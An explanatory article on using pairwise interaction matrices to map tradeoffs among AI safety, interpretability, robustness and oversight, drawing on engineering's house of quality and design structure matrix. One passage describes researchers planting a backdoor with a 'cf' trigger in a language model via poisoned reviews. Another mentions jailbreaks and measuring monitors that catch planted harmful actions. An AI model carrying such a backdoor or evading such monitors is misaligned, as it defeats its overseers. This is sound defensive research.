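# Can pairwise interaction matrices capture tradeoffs among AI safety properties?

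## What is a pairwise interaction matrix, and what can a cell in it mean?

A pairwise interaction matrix is a square table that lists the same items down the side and along the top. Each cell records whether the item in its row and the item in its column help each other, hinder each other or do neither. Engineers have used such tables for decades. Examples include the "roof" of correlations on top of a house of quality, which is a product-planning chart, and the design structure matrix, which maps the dependencies among the parts of a system.

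For an AI system the items might be safety, interpretability, robustness and oversight, and the finished table might look like this (the signs are invented):

| | Safety | Interpretability | Robustness | Oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Safety** | | 0 | + | + |
| **Interpretability** | | | − | + |
| **Robustness** | | | | 0 |
| **Oversight** | | | | |

Half the table is blank because the matrix is symmetric, meaning the entry for A and B always equals the entry for B and A. A directed matrix uses both halves, with one cell for the effect of A on B and another for the effect of B on A.

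A minus sign in the cell for interpretability and robustness could stand for several claims, which need different experiments to test. It could mean that models that score well on one tend to score badly on the other, that no system can do well on both, that making a model more robust makes it harder to interpret, or that two particular techniques work badly together.

Many tables in AI safety are inventories rather than pairwise interaction matrices. In *The Missing Layer* (2026), for instance, the rows are five technical layers of an oversight system, and the columns are six concerns, such as robustness and accountability. Each cell lists the tools that exist for that layer and concern. Such a table can show where tools are missing, but it has no place to record a conflict between two items.

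### Why a team would want one

NIST, the US standards agency, describes what makes an AI system trustworthy in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), which it is now revising. The chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* groups the characteristics under seven headings: safety, privacy, fairness, validity with reliability, security with resilience, accountability with transparency, and explainability with interpretability. NIST says these characteristics "influence each other". Interpretability can conflict with privacy, and accuracy with interpretability. In one of NIST's examples, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which in turn affects fairness.

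Seven characteristics make 21 pairs, which fit on a page but are too many to keep in one's head. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, calls the interactions among the components of trustworthiness "understudied". Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed eighteen senior practitioners and found a similar gap in the literature, where writers usually present the properties as things a system should have all at once and offer no structured way to describe how organisations trade one against another. A matrix is an obvious way to provide that structure.

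A pairwise interaction matrix would not settle the tradeoffs. NIST states that analysis can show that a tradeoff exists and how large it is, but that deciding what to give up depends on the values at stake.

### Four properties and how to measure them

A cell can only be as precise as the definitions of the two items it relates, and different authors use the terms for these four properties differently.

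The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines a safe system as one "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through tools, limits safety to unintended harm and treats deliberate attacks as a matter of security. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that a user writes to get round a model's safeguards, is therefore a safety failure under the first definition and a security failure under the second. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that measures something simpler. Evaluator models read a system's answers to prompts about violent crime, weapons, privacy and other hazards. The safety score is based on the share of answers that break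 no rule, and the remaining share is the harmful-response rate. The benchmark covers only single exchanges in English, so a good score is evidence about those exchanges and not about long conversations.

Robustness, for NIST, means that a system keeps performing as well as usual when circumstances vary. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* it is "behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances", which builds safety into the definition. The benchmark makes the same link in numbers. Goel and colleagues define a Resilience Gap:

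Resilience Gap = safe-response rate − safe-response rate under jailbreak attack

Of the 39 models that MLCommons tested, none had a jailbreak score equal to its safety rating. The gap between the two scores is a sensible headline figure, but it can mislead in a matrix because it is calculated partly from the safety score. Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time in ordinary use and 70% of the time under attack, a gap of 20 points. If new training raises the first figure to 95% and doesn't change the second, the gap grows to 25 points. A matrix that uses the gap will then show safety training damaging robustness, although the model resists attack as well as before. The safe-response rate under attack is a better entry, but we should still expect some positive correlation between it and the safety score because they share hazards and evaluators.

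Robustness and safety are also logically related. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* points out that robustness is often necessary for safety. It is not sufficient, though, because an agent can reliably pursue the wrong objective.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines interpretability as "the degree to which humans can understand the inner workings of an AI model". NIST uses the word for the meaning of a system's output in light of its purpose, and reserves "explainability" for the mechanisms underneath. Measures vary even more than definitions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, compares six schools of interpretability research that each measure it differently. One judges by performance on proxy tasks. Another checks whether a model's reports about itself match its actual mechanisms. The most ambitious school uses faithfulness, which is whether an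 explanation matches the computation that produced the output, and simulatability, which is how well a person with the explanation can predict what the model will do. Simulatability is probably the easiest to put in a table, because it is a percentage of correct predictions.

Oversight is the most loosely defined of the four properties. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) say in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that human control requires practical means to "inspect, redirect, interrupt, or correct a system". A team can measure this by planting harmful actions in a test run and calculating the share that human reviewers or automated monitors catch and stop at a fixed false-alarm rate.

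Oversight overlaps heavily with related properties. Pu and colleagues put interpretability inside a theme they call Effective Oversight, beside human control and accountability, and concede that their groups of requirements "are not mutually exclusive in practice". *The Missing Layer* makes legibility, which includes interpretability, the bottom layer of an oversight system. NIST lists the ability to shut a system down among the practical approaches to safety. If the oversight score gives credit for readable decisions, any gain in interpretability raises it automatically, and the plus sign in that cell only reflects how oversight was defined. Scoring oversight by whether a monitor catches planted actions avoids this, since the monitor can succeed or fail whether or not anyone understands the model.

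The choice of rows can remove a cell. Steinle compares five frameworks. The European Union's expert group has a single heading for "Robustness and Safety", so a matrix built from it would have no cell for a tradeoff between the two. The evaluation suite TrustLLM lists them separately, which would give the tradeoff one cell. DecodingTrust, another suite, splits robustness into three characteristics and has toxicity where others have safety, so the tradeoff could appear in up to three cells.

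### Properties and interventions

A property is a quality that a team wants from a system. An intervention is something the team does to get it, such as using a training method, a filter, or a monitor. Robustness is a property. One intervention to improve it is adversarial training, in which developers construct inputs that make a model fail and then train it to handle them. The distinction matters when filling in a directed matrix because researchers can't change robustness directly and measure the effect on interpretability. They can measure the effect of adversarial training, but a different method of improving robustness might have a different effect.

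Security researchers already organise their measurements this way. *SoK* (2023), a survey, linked defences (its word for interventions) to the risks they affect wherever evidence existed, and identified links that nobody had yet measured. *Amulet* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) then introduced a software library for measuring such links. It distinguishes properties (security, privacy and fairness), risks that violate a property, attacks that carry out a risk, defences against it, and metrics. The paper describes eight risks and six types of defence, so a table pairing every defence with every risk has 48 cells and is not square.

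To get a square matrix from a table of interventions and properties, a team has to pick one intervention to stand for each property. The diagonal then holds the effect of each intervention on its own target, and the other cells hold side effects. This loses information. A team with three candidate interventions for each of four properties has a full table of 12 rows and 4 columns, with 36 side effects to measure. In the square matrix, a single row labelled "robustness" doesn't show which of the three candidates produced its numbers.

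### Four things a cell can hold

**A correlation across models.** Take a set of models, score each on properties A and B, and compute

r(A, B) = Σ(aₘ − ā)(bₘ − b̄) / √[Σ(aₘ − ā)² · Σ(bₘ − b̄)²]

where aₘ and bₘ are the two scores of model m, ā and b̄ are the averages, and the sums run over all the models. Swapping A and B leaves the formula unchanged, so a matrix of correlations is symmetric. It is also cheap, because leaderboards already publish the scores.

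A correlation between two scores across models does not show what happens to those scores when somebody changes a model. In the DecodingTrust scores for 2023 models that Steinle reprints, toxicity fell from 47 to 41 (higher is better) from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, while adversarial robustness rose from 56.7 to 64.0, which looks like a tradeoff. But with Alpaca, a much smaller open model, included, the correlation across the three is about +0.79, because Alpaca scores lower on both measures (22 and 46.4). Three models are far too few for a serious estimate, but thirty could have the same problem, because size, age and the developer's budget can move all the scores together and hide a tradeoff that every one of those developers faces.

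**Joint feasibility.** Here the cell answers yes or no. Fix a level for each property, say a and b, and a set of systems S. The cell is

1 if some system s in S has A(s) ≥ a and B(s) ≥ b; otherwise 0

This too is symmetric, because "A and B" is the same condition as "B and A". A single system that meets both levels is enough for a yes, however rare it is, so the answer can be yes even when the two properties are negatively correlated. Steinle reports an argument of this form from advocates of interpretable models. They say that among the models that perform about equally well on a task, there are often several that humans can understand, so performance and interpretability need not conflict even if most of the good models are opaque.

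Engineers who build learning agents call this idea constrained optimisation. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* gives the standard form, which is to choose the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping each of several costs below its own limit. The problem is feasible if some behaviour stays within all the limits. Feasibility depends on where those limits are set, so a cell marked "compatible" is of little use to a team unless it gives the limits for both properties. Infeasibility is also much harder to establish than feasibility, because it takes a proof, or a search thorough enough that failing to find a system is evidence that none exists.

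**A cross-effect.** This is the reading most people have in mind when they say that one safety measure "hurts" another property. Apply intervention i, which targets some other property, and see what happens to property j:

C(i → j) = Pⱼ(system with i) − Pⱼ(system without i)

Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor in a three-billion-parameter language model that judges whether film reviews are favourable. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker teaches a model through doctored training examples. Here, the rule was that any review containing the letters "cf" belongs to the class the attacker chose. The researchers then trained the model with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one training record can influence the result. It is meant to keep outsiders from working out who or what was in the data, not to stop backdoors, but with 67 doctored records out of 67,349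 it cut the attack's success rate from 98.9% to 2.0%. With 3,367 doctored records it made almost no difference, because limiting the influence of single records does little when thousands of them teach the same rule.

The opposite cell holds the effect of a backdoor defence on privacy. To fill it, a team would apply a defence such as ONION, which deletes words that a language model scores as unlikely in context, and then test how easily an attacker can tell whether a given record was in the training data. The two cells involve different interventions and different measures on different scales, so they would be equal only by coincidence. A matrix of cross-effects therefore has to be directed in general.

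Some cross-effects are too small to matter. Adversarial training raised an attacker's accuracy at guessing a person's race from a model of census data from 58.6% to 60.6%. Waheed and colleagues treat changes of under five points as ordinary variation between runs, so this cell is as good as zero. (They call side effects of this kind "unintended interactions". The name is unfortunate, because statisticians use "interaction" for something else.)

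**An interaction effect.** This concerns two interventions and one outcome. Write f(10) for the outcome with only the first intervention in place, f(01) with only the second, f(11) with both and f(00) with neither. The interaction effect is

f(11) − f(10) − f(01) + f(00)

It measures how far the result of the pair departs from the sum of the separate results. Medical researchers use the same expression when they test two treatments in one trial, as *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* sets out. Epidemiologists call it the interaction contrast, and *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* contains the identity that makes it symmetric:

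[f(11) − f(01)] − [f(10) − f(00)] = [f(11) − f(10)] − [f(01) − f(00)]

The left side is the change in the first intervention's effect when the second is present, and the right side is the change in the second's effect when the first is present. Both sides rearrange the same four numbers, so the symmetry follows from arithmetic and is not evidence about AI systems. It does assume that "both" is a single condition. If the order in which the interventions are applied changes the resulting system (an order effect), f(11) has two values and so does the interaction.

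Two interventions may weaken each other's effect on harmful responses but strengthen each other's effect on the rate at which monitors catch bad actions. Each outcome therefore needs its own symmetric matrix, so a team that cares about four properties needs four matrices.

### A worked example

Suppose a team has two interventions. A is extra safety training. B is a filter that rewrites suspicious prompts before the model sees them. The team measures the share of test prompts that draw a harmful response, with these results (all the figures are invented):

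| | Without B | With B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Without A** | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| **With A** | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Safety training alone cuts the rate by 0.15, and the filter alone cuts it by 0.10. If the two effects simply added up, the pair would cut it by 0.25, to 0.15. The real figure is 0.28, so the interaction effect is

0.28 − 0.25 − 0.30 + 0.40 = +0.13

Because the outcome is a harm, a positive number is bad. Perhaps the filter removes the wording that the trained model uses to recognise a dangerous request.

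The +0.13 can be calculated starting from either intervention. Without safety training, the filter lowers the harmful rate by 0.10; with safety training, it raises the rate by 0.03, a difference of 0.13. Without the filter, safety training lowers the rate by 0.15; with the filter, it lowers the rate by only 0.02, again a difference of 0.13. This symmetric number is correct, but it doesn't show what the team most needs to know, which is that a model with safety training is better off without the filter. To learn that, they need the single effects or the four original rates. It is also unclear what a bare plus or minus would mean for this pair. Each intervention helps on its own, and the two together are better than neither (0.28 against 0.40) but worse than safety training alone (0.25).

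Now change one number. Let the rate with both interventions be 0.17. By addition the interaction is

0.17 − 0.25 − 0.30 + 0.40 = +0.02

so the two still get in each other's way a little. But there is another reasonable way to predict the joint result. Safety training leaves 0.25/0.40 = 62.5% of the original harm, and the filter leaves 0.30/0.40 = 75%. If each removes its usual proportion of whatever the other lets through, the joint rate should be

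0.40 × 0.625 × 0.75 = 0.1875

The observed 0.17 is lower than the 0.1875 that multiplication predicts, so on that scale the two interventions help each other. The same four measurements therefore give a minus sign under addition and a plus sign under multiplication, and neither calculation contains a mistake. The signs differ for any joint rate between 0.15 and 0.1875. A third common scale, based on odds, predicts about 0.176, so it gives the same sign as multiplication at a joint rate of 0.17 and the same sign as addition at 0.18.

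Epidemiologists have long known that whether two factors interact can depend on the scale. *Power for tests of interaction* works through ten typical kinds of interaction, two of which are larger than addition predicts and smaller than multiplication predicts. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* makes the stronger claim that when two factors both influence an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of the two scales. In the example, a joint rate of exactly 0.15 would mean no interaction on the additive scale, but it is below the 0.1875 that multiplication predicts. A zero in the cell therefore means no interaction on the scale used to calculate it, but not necessarily on the other scale.

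If a team wants to know how many harmful responses reach the public, addition is the natural scale. It shows that 1,000 prompts led to 170 harmful responses when 150 were predicted. If the interventions are successive filters, multiplication is more suitable, because the failure rates of independent filters multiply. Either scale works, provided the team labels the matrix with the one it used.

Noise is also a bigger problem than people expect, because the interaction combines the errors of four measurements. With 1,000 separate prompts in each of the four conditions, the +0.02 interaction has a standard error of about 0.028, so the team could not distinguish it from zero. The +0.13 in the first version is more than four times its standard error and would be hard to dismiss as noise.

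### From pairs to larger combinations

With two interventions, the four rates determine everything. The example fits in one line:

f = 0.40 − 0.15A − 0.10B + 0.13AB

where A and B are 1 when the intervention is in place and 0 when it is not. The same thing works for any number n of on/off interventions. If x₁ to xₙ are the switches, then

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = b₀ + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ bᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + … + b₁₂…ₙx₁x₂…xₙ

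The first term is the outcome with every switch off. The next terms are the single effects, the pair interactions, the triple interactions and so on, up to one term for all n switches together, with each pair or triple counted once. The formula requires no assumption about how AI systems behave, because it has 2ⁿ terms for the 2ⁿ possible settings of the switches, and some choice of the numbers b always reproduces the measurements exactly.

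A triple term has a concrete meaning. For interventions A, B and C it is the interaction of A and B when C is on, minus the interaction of A and B when C is off:

[f(111) − f(101) − f(011) + f(001)] − [f(110) − f(100) − f(010) + f(000)]

If the three-way interaction among A, B and C is zero, the interaction between A and B measured without C also holds in a system that contains C. If it isn't zero, the value in the cell for A and B depends on whether C is present, so two teams can honestly report different values if only one of them had C running.

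A symmetric matrix can hold the pairwise effects, and also the single effects if they go on the diagonal. Together with the starting value b₀, which is written separately, this gives 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 terms. The matrix implicitly sets all other terms to zero.

| Interventions | Terms in full | Starting value, singles and pairs | Terms left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
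| 4 | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| 6 | 64 | 22 | 42 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 | 968 |

With four interventions, the 16 terms are one starting value, four single effects, six pair terms, four three-way terms and one four-way term. The table keeps the first 11 and leaves out the three-way and four-way terms. How much this omission matters depends on the size of those five terms, which has to be measured by experiment. These counts are for one outcome, so a team that tracks four outcomes has 64 terms, and its four tables keep 44 of them.

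Counting properties instead of interventions gives similar numbers, but they mean something different. Safety, interpretability, robustness and oversight form six pairs, so a symmetric matrix has six cells to fill and a directed one has twelve. The four properties also form four groups of three and one group of four, but neither matrix has cells for these.

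## What did engineers learn from the roof of the house of quality?

Quality function deployment is a method for turning what customers want from a product into decisions about how to build it. Yoji Akao introduced it in Japan in the late 1960s, and it reached Europe and America in 1983. Its best-known chart is the house of quality, whose triangular roof is a symmetric matrix showing how a product's technical characteristics affect one another. Product teams had problems with the roof even though they mostly work on familiar products that they can measure cheaply, so a similar matrix for AI systems will probably have those problems too.

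### A house for a car door

John Hauser and Don Clausing popularised the chart among American managers with a 1988 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, which uses a car door as its example. A team using the chart starts with customer needs, in the customers' own words: the door should be easy to close from outside, let in no road noise and not leak in the rain. The team weights each need by importance, then lists technical characteristics, which engineers can measure and alter, and notes whether it wants more or less of each.

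Next comes the relationship matrix, with needs down the side and characteristics along the top. Leary, Burvill and Weir (2005), in *Proposed Quality Function Deployment Enhancements*, describe the scoring that engineering textbooks teach: 9 for a strong relation, 3 for a moderate one and 1 for a weak one. The uneven steps push the team towards the few characteristics that matter most to customers. To find the priority of a characteristic, the team multiplies each score in its column by the weight of the need and adds up the products:

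wⱼ = Σᵢ dᵢRᵢⱼ

Here dᵢ is the weight of need i, and Rᵢⱼ is the score that relates it to characteristic j. With invented weights and scores, a small house for the door looks like this:

| Customer need | Weight | Closing energy (want less) | Seal resistance (want more) | Window sound insulation (want more) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to close from outside | 5 | 9 | | |
| No road noise | 4 | | 3 | 9 |
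| Doesn't leak in rain | 3 | | 9 | |
| **Weighted sum** | | **45** | **39** | **36** |

Seal resistance, for instance, gets 4 × 3 = 12 from road noise and 3 × 9 = 27 from leaks.

The roof comes last, and pairs the characteristics with each other. The textbooks that Leary and colleagues reviewed all allow five levels, from strong negative to strong positive. Laid flat and reduced to plain signs, the roof of this house is:

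| | Closing energy | Seal resistance | Window sound insulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Closing energy** | | − | 0 |
| **Seal resistance** | | | 0 |
| **Window sound insulation** | | | |

A tighter seal keeps out water and noise but makes the door harder to close, so the entry is a minus. Hauser and Clausing mark the same conflict. The minus means that the team wants more seal resistance and less closing energy, even though the two rise together. The sign therefore depends on the team's goals as well as on the physics. Of the possible readings of a cell, this is closest to a cross-effect, except that one entry has to cover both directions.

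### What the roof does to the arithmetic

In the basic method, the roof does not affect the weighted sums, which are 45, 39 and 36 whether it contains a minus or is blank.

Many teams don't draw the roof. In a doctoral thesis at Massey University, *Improvement to Quality Function Deployment Methodology*, Iqbal (2017) gathered statistics on published case studies and found that only 45% showed it. Half of those left it out of the final weights, so fewer than a quarter of the studies used it in their calculations. Iqbal suggests that teams lack the time to measure the correlations and have no easy way to include them. In one study he cites, the researchers found it too hard to measure every pair, so they assumed that no characteristic affected any other. A reader of such a house can't tell these assumed zeros from ones that somebody checked.

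*Determining customer‐oriented technical importance ratings* (2005), an evaluative study, is among the works arguing that a characteristic's rating should take account of the roof as well as the relationship matrix. The best-known formula for doing so comes from *On How to Prioritize Design Requirements During the QFD Planning Process* (Wasserman, 1993), which extended a technique called normalisation to cover dependencies between characteristics.

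Without the roof, normalisation divides each score by the total of its row, so that the points distributed for each need add up to its weight. In the door example, all 5 points for ease of closing go to closing energy. Of the 4 points for road noise, 1 goes to the seal and 3 go to the window. All 3 points for leaks go to the seal. The priorities become 5 for closing energy, 4 for the seal and 3 for the window.

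To include the roof, the team replaces each sign with a number γ between −1 and 1, and sets γ to 1 for each characteristic paired with itself. Domingos, Silva and Pereira, in *On the Use of the Quality Function Deployment Matrix*, write out the new score as

R″ᵢⱼ = Σₖ Rᵢₖγₖⱼ / Σₘ Σₖ Rᵢₖγₖₘ

The top line adds to each characteristic the effects that reach it through the others, and the bottom line rescales the row so that it sums to 1. Suppose the minus between closing energy and seal resistance is scored as −0.5. The first row of the door's matrix, (9, 0, 0), becomes (9, −4.5, 0), and dividing by its sum, 4.5, gives (2, −1, 0). The second row, (0, 3, 9), becomes (−1.5, 3, 9) and then about (−0.14, 0.29, 0.86). The third ends up as (−1, 2, 0). Multiplying the rows by the weights 5, 4 and 3 and adding them gives priorities of 6.4 for closing energy, 2.1 for the seal and 3.4 for the window.

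The seal has dropped from second place to third, but this depends on the number the team chose for its minus sign. The seal stays second at −0.25 and falls to third at about −0.30. Engineers who agree that the two goals conflict moderately could easily differ by that much.

The formula's results make less sense as the conflict gets stronger. At −0.9, the seal's priority is −13.7, even though the seal is the only item in the table that keeps out rain. At −1, the formula divides by zero. The formula is least usable for pairs in near-total conflict, which are the pairs a team would most want to identify using the roof.

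In 2014, Chen and Chen objected to another feature of the formula, which is that it can create a relation where the engineers had recorded none. Domingos and colleagues call this a "huge incongruity". In the example, the formula gives seal resistance a score of −1 for ease of closing, a cell the team had left blank. The objection is only partly convincing. A tight seal does make a door harder to close, because it raises the closing energy, so the new entry describes a real indirect effect. The formula has added something true if the blank meant "no direct relation", but it contradicts the engineers if the blank meant "no effect at all". If the team had already allowed for the indirect effect when it scored the cell, the formula would count that effect twice. A house of quality has no place to record which of these the team meant.

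Chen and Chen proposed to multiply each score by the sum of that characteristic's column in the roof, and then to normalise, which keeps every blank blank. The example then comes out as follows:

| Calculation | Closing energy | Seal resistance | Window sound insulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normalised, no roof | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Wasserman's formula, γ = −0.25 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Wasserman's formula, γ = −0.5 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
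| Wasserman's formula, γ = −0.9 | 21.8 | −13.7 | 3.9 |
| Chen and Chen's formula, γ = −0.5 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

With the same roof and γ = −0.5, the two formulas rank different characteristics second. Chen and Chen's version avoids negative priorities here, but the roof cannot change how it distributes the points for ease of closing or for leaks, however severe the conflict, because each of those needs depends on a single characteristic.

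Iqbal reports that other formulas for including the roof also have shortcomings and can give invalid results. His alternative compares a team's roof with two imaginary ones, an "ideal" roof in which every correlation is +1 and an "undesirable" one in which every correlation is −1. For each characteristic, he divides the sum of the distances to the ideal by the sum of the distances to the undesirable. This avoids Wasserman's negative priorities, but it hides conflicts in another way, because a characteristic that fully supports one neighbour and completely opposes another has the same total distance from each extreme, 2, as a characteristic with no connection to either neighbour.

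The roof also rests on the assumption that positive correlations are good. Iqbal lists this among the method's limits, since some teams may prefer characteristics that they can change independently. Later critics also argue that a strong positive link is not always something to maximise. For example, more alloy makes steel harder, but too much makes it brittle.

### Signs that change with the design

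Formulas like these treat the entries as fixed numbers. Several engineers have questioned this assumption, starting with the relationship matrix. *Understanding the product* (Johansson, 2020) summarises a 2007 critique by van de Poel, who concluded that correlations between customer needs and product properties are not always constant or positive. Leary and Burvill raised the related problem the same year that some characteristics help with one need and harm another.

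Leary and colleagues had already illustrated it with a hypothetical rifle. The customer cares equally about portability and accuracy, each with a weight of 5. A lighter rifle is easier to carry, but it recoils more and so shoots less accurately. In a standard house both relations score 9, because the scale has no negative numbers, and mass gets a priority of 90. A telescopic sight, which affects only accuracy, gets 45. The team would then put most of its effort into making the rifle lighter and gain nothing, since every improvement in portability reduces accuracy by as much.

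Leary and colleagues propose signed scores, which reduce the priority of mass from 90 to 0. The signed scores are a better guide to where effort will be useful. But a characteristic that no customer cares about would also score 0, whereas mass strongly affects both needs, in opposite directions. An AI team that added up the pluses and minuses in an intervention's row of side effects would have the same difficulty, because a total of zero could mean that the intervention is harmless or that it greatly improves one property and greatly damages another.

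Another problem with the roof is that the correct sign can depend on the current design, even when the physics stays the same. Leary and colleagues show this with a hydraulic switch. The force needed to work the switch must be low enough for a person to press it and high enough that nobody does so by accident. The pressure is constant, so the force rises and falls with the area of the cylinder, which the designer wants to make as small as possible. While the force is above the permitted range, shrinking the cylinder brings it closer, so the two goals support each other. Once the force is below the range, shrinking the cylinder moves it further away, and the goals conflict. Leary and colleagues therefore suggest that, for any characteristic with a target value, the roof should record that a link exists but leave out its sign.

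A change of design can also remove a conflict. If a small motor pulls the car door shut over the last centimetre, a tight seal no longer makes the door hard for a person to close. The minus sign applied to doors that people push shut by hand. The QFD Institute's *Redecorate your House of Quality (HoQ)*, an undated article by Glenn Mazur, gives this as a reason to leave the roof until later in a project. The signs depend on the design, so a team that fills them in before choosing one doesn't yet know which design they describe.

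### Influence that runs one way

A bigger battery gives a mobile phone more time between charges, but lengthening that time by other means, such as dimming the screen, does not make the battery bigger. A symmetric roof has only one cell for the pair, so it cannot record that the effect runs only one way. Gökay Emel, Petriçli and Kayguluoğlu (2022), in *Integrating Quality Function Deployment with Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Resolving Correlation Issues*, take this example from earlier work on asymmetric roofs. They add that the link matters to a customer who wants to use the phone for a long time but is irrelevant to one who wants a simple interface. They therefore use a square directed matrix as the roof, with a separate copy for each customer need.

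The researchers tried the method at a company that makes dies for stamping car parts out of sheet metal. Three experts judged how nine technical characteristics affect one another with respect to each of nine needs. That makes 27 matrices with 72 cells each, or 1,944 cells to consider, compared with 36 in a single ordinary roof. After the researchers merged the matrices, only nine of the 72 cells contained a link, and no pair of characteristics was linked in both directions. The researchers regard loops as a fault and would have revised the lists if they had found one. The links are based on three people's opinions rather than measurements, but if the experts were right, a symmetric roof would have wrongly implied a second influence, in the opposite direction, for every pair it marked.

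Including the directed roof changed the rank of all nine characteristics. The hardness of the tool steel fell from first to seventh. Blank-holder force, the pressure that holds the metal sheet in place during stamping, rose from fifth to first. It would be easy to take this as proof that correlations matter enormously, but much of the change comes from the formula:

final weight = √(100 × priority from the relationship matrix / total influence on other characteristics)

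A characteristic with large effects on others moves down the list, because Gökay Emel and colleagues want to favour "manageable" characteristics, which a team can change without disturbing the rest of the design. The formula uses only the size of an influence, not its sign, so a helpful side effect lowers the rank as much as a harmful one of the same size. The researchers defend this by arguing that positive links can also cause trouble, for instance by leading two teams to duplicate each other's work.

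For characteristics that affect nothing else, the researchers replace the zero in the denominator with 0.01, and that choice has a large effect on the ranking. The time to replace a part has a priority of only 0.03 in the relationship matrix, compared with 0.37 for the repeatability of the machines that cut the die's parts. Yet replacement time ranks fourth and repeatability sixth. If the researchers had used 0.05, the smallest outgoing influence in the merged roof, repeatability would rank higher.

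The published figures also show the effect of direction alone. Blank-holder force has the highest total of incoming and outgoing influence of any characteristic, 0.87, but all of it is incoming. A symmetric roof cannot separate the two. Putting the total into the same formula drops blank-holder force from first place to eighth, even though the judged strengths of the links stay the same.

### Do the scores carry information?

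All these calculations treat the scores as measured quantities. A strong relation scores 9 and a moderate one 3, but nobody has measured whether the first is three times as strong. The QFD Institute regards this as the most basic error in the traditional house, because scores that only rank things cannot be meaningfully multiplied or added.

The small house for the car door shows how the choice of scores can change the priorities. If strong relations score 5 instead of 9, the weighted sums change from 45, 39 and 36 to 25, 27 and 20. Seal resistance becomes the top priority, although the engineers' judgments are the same. This happens whenever a strong relation scores less than 6.

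Andrew Olewnik and Kemper Lewis argued in 2008 that the house of quality is a poor source of quantitative information for design decisions. Iqbal, however, applied several of the scales that practitioners use to the relationship matrix and found that the choice made no significant difference to the final order, though he cautions that values outside the usual range might. He also found that characteristics with different final weights can be statistically indistinguishable, so the difference between second and third place may be due to chance. Changing the scale may therefore matter little when the order was already partly arbitrary. The switch in first place in the door example is of this kind, since 45 and 39 are close.

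Johansson tried to check the scores in a different way, using a coffee cup. He drew up an ordinary relationship matrix between eleven customer needs and the cup's measurable properties. He then calculated the same connections indirectly, from needs to functions, from functions to parts such as the lid and handle, and from parts to properties. In many places the high calculated values matched the original scores. Elsewhere the calculation gave large values where the original matrix had no connection, or nothing where it had one. Two reasonable procedures can therefore produce different matrices even for an object as simple as a cup. The comparison doesn't show which matrix was wrong, because the indirect calculation also rests on estimates. Johansson thought the most useful part was working out why they differed, which led to a better understanding of the product.

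### The roof as an aid to conversation

That is close to what the house's defenders say it was for. *How Puritan-Bennett Used the House of Quality*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article about a maker of medical equipment, describes the chart as a way for a team to understand customers and translate their wishes into engineering terms. When the roof shows a minus, the engineer responsible for the door seal knows to talk to the engineer responsible for the hinges and latch before either sets a target.

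Many of the objections matter less when the roof is used to show which engineers should talk. When the two engineers meet, they can settle whether the conflict is −0.25 or −0.5 and whether the influence runs one way or both. If the sign is wrong, they have wasted a short meeting. A wrongly blank cell is more serious, because the engineers then have no reason to talk.

There is some evidence that using the house helps team members communicate more. In 1992, Abbie Griffin and John Hauser compared a product team that used the house with one that used a traditional process in which managers review each phase. Members of the first team communicated more with each other directly, rather than through management. Two teams are a small sample, and because the study compared the whole method, the roof's contribution is unknown.

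The QFD Institute goes further than most critics and now advises against starting with the traditional house. According to Mazur, the roof "was never a standard room" and came from a study to fix a known fault in an existing product. The institute's *Your boss demands a House of Quality (HoQ)*, also undated, recommends a faster method called Blitz QFD and claims that the international standard ISO 16355 has made the older charts obsolete. The institute sells courses in both the method and the standard, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its advice not to start with the house is still sound, because the hydraulic switch shows that engineers can only put a definite sign in the roof once they know which design and which range of values they are considering.

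## What did engineers learn from the design structure matrix?

A design structure matrix (DSM) is a square table of the dependencies among the parts, tasks or teams of a system. Donald Steward named the method in 1981. Unlike the roof of a house of quality, a DSM usually shows which element depends on which. Engineers have also developed ways to trace effects through several cells, so the DSM is a better test than the roof of how much a team can learn from a table of pairs.

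### Building and reading a matrix

Suppose a team is adding a filter for dangerous prompts to a chatbot and lists five tasks in no particular order. A cross means the task in the row needs results from the task in the column.

| | Release notes | Train filter | Test attacks | Set threshold | Write policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Release notes** | | | X | X | |
| **Train filter** | | | X | | X |
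| **Test attacks** | | X | | X | |
| **Set threshold** | | X | | | |
| **Write policy** | | | | | |

To train the filter, the team needs a policy on what to block. It also needs the results of the test attacks, because it retrains the filter on attacks that got through. Five of the seven crosses are above the diagonal, and each of these marks a task that needs something from a task further down the list. A team that worked down this list would therefore write the release notes before it had anything to report.

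Changing the order of the rows, and of the columns to match, leaves the dependencies as they were but gives a more sensible schedule:

| | Write policy | Train filter | Set threshold | Test attacks | Release notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Write policy** | | | | | |
| **Train filter** | X | | | X | |
| **Set threshold** | | X | | | |
| **Test attacks** | | X | X | | |
| **Release notes** | | | X | X | |

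One cross remains above the diagonal. Every possible order of the tasks leaves at least one there, because training, setting the threshold and testing form a loop. The team will have to repeat the loop and can budget time for that. *The Design Structure Matrix*, an introduction to the method, calls the method's ability to handle loops extremely important, since most engineering work contains them.

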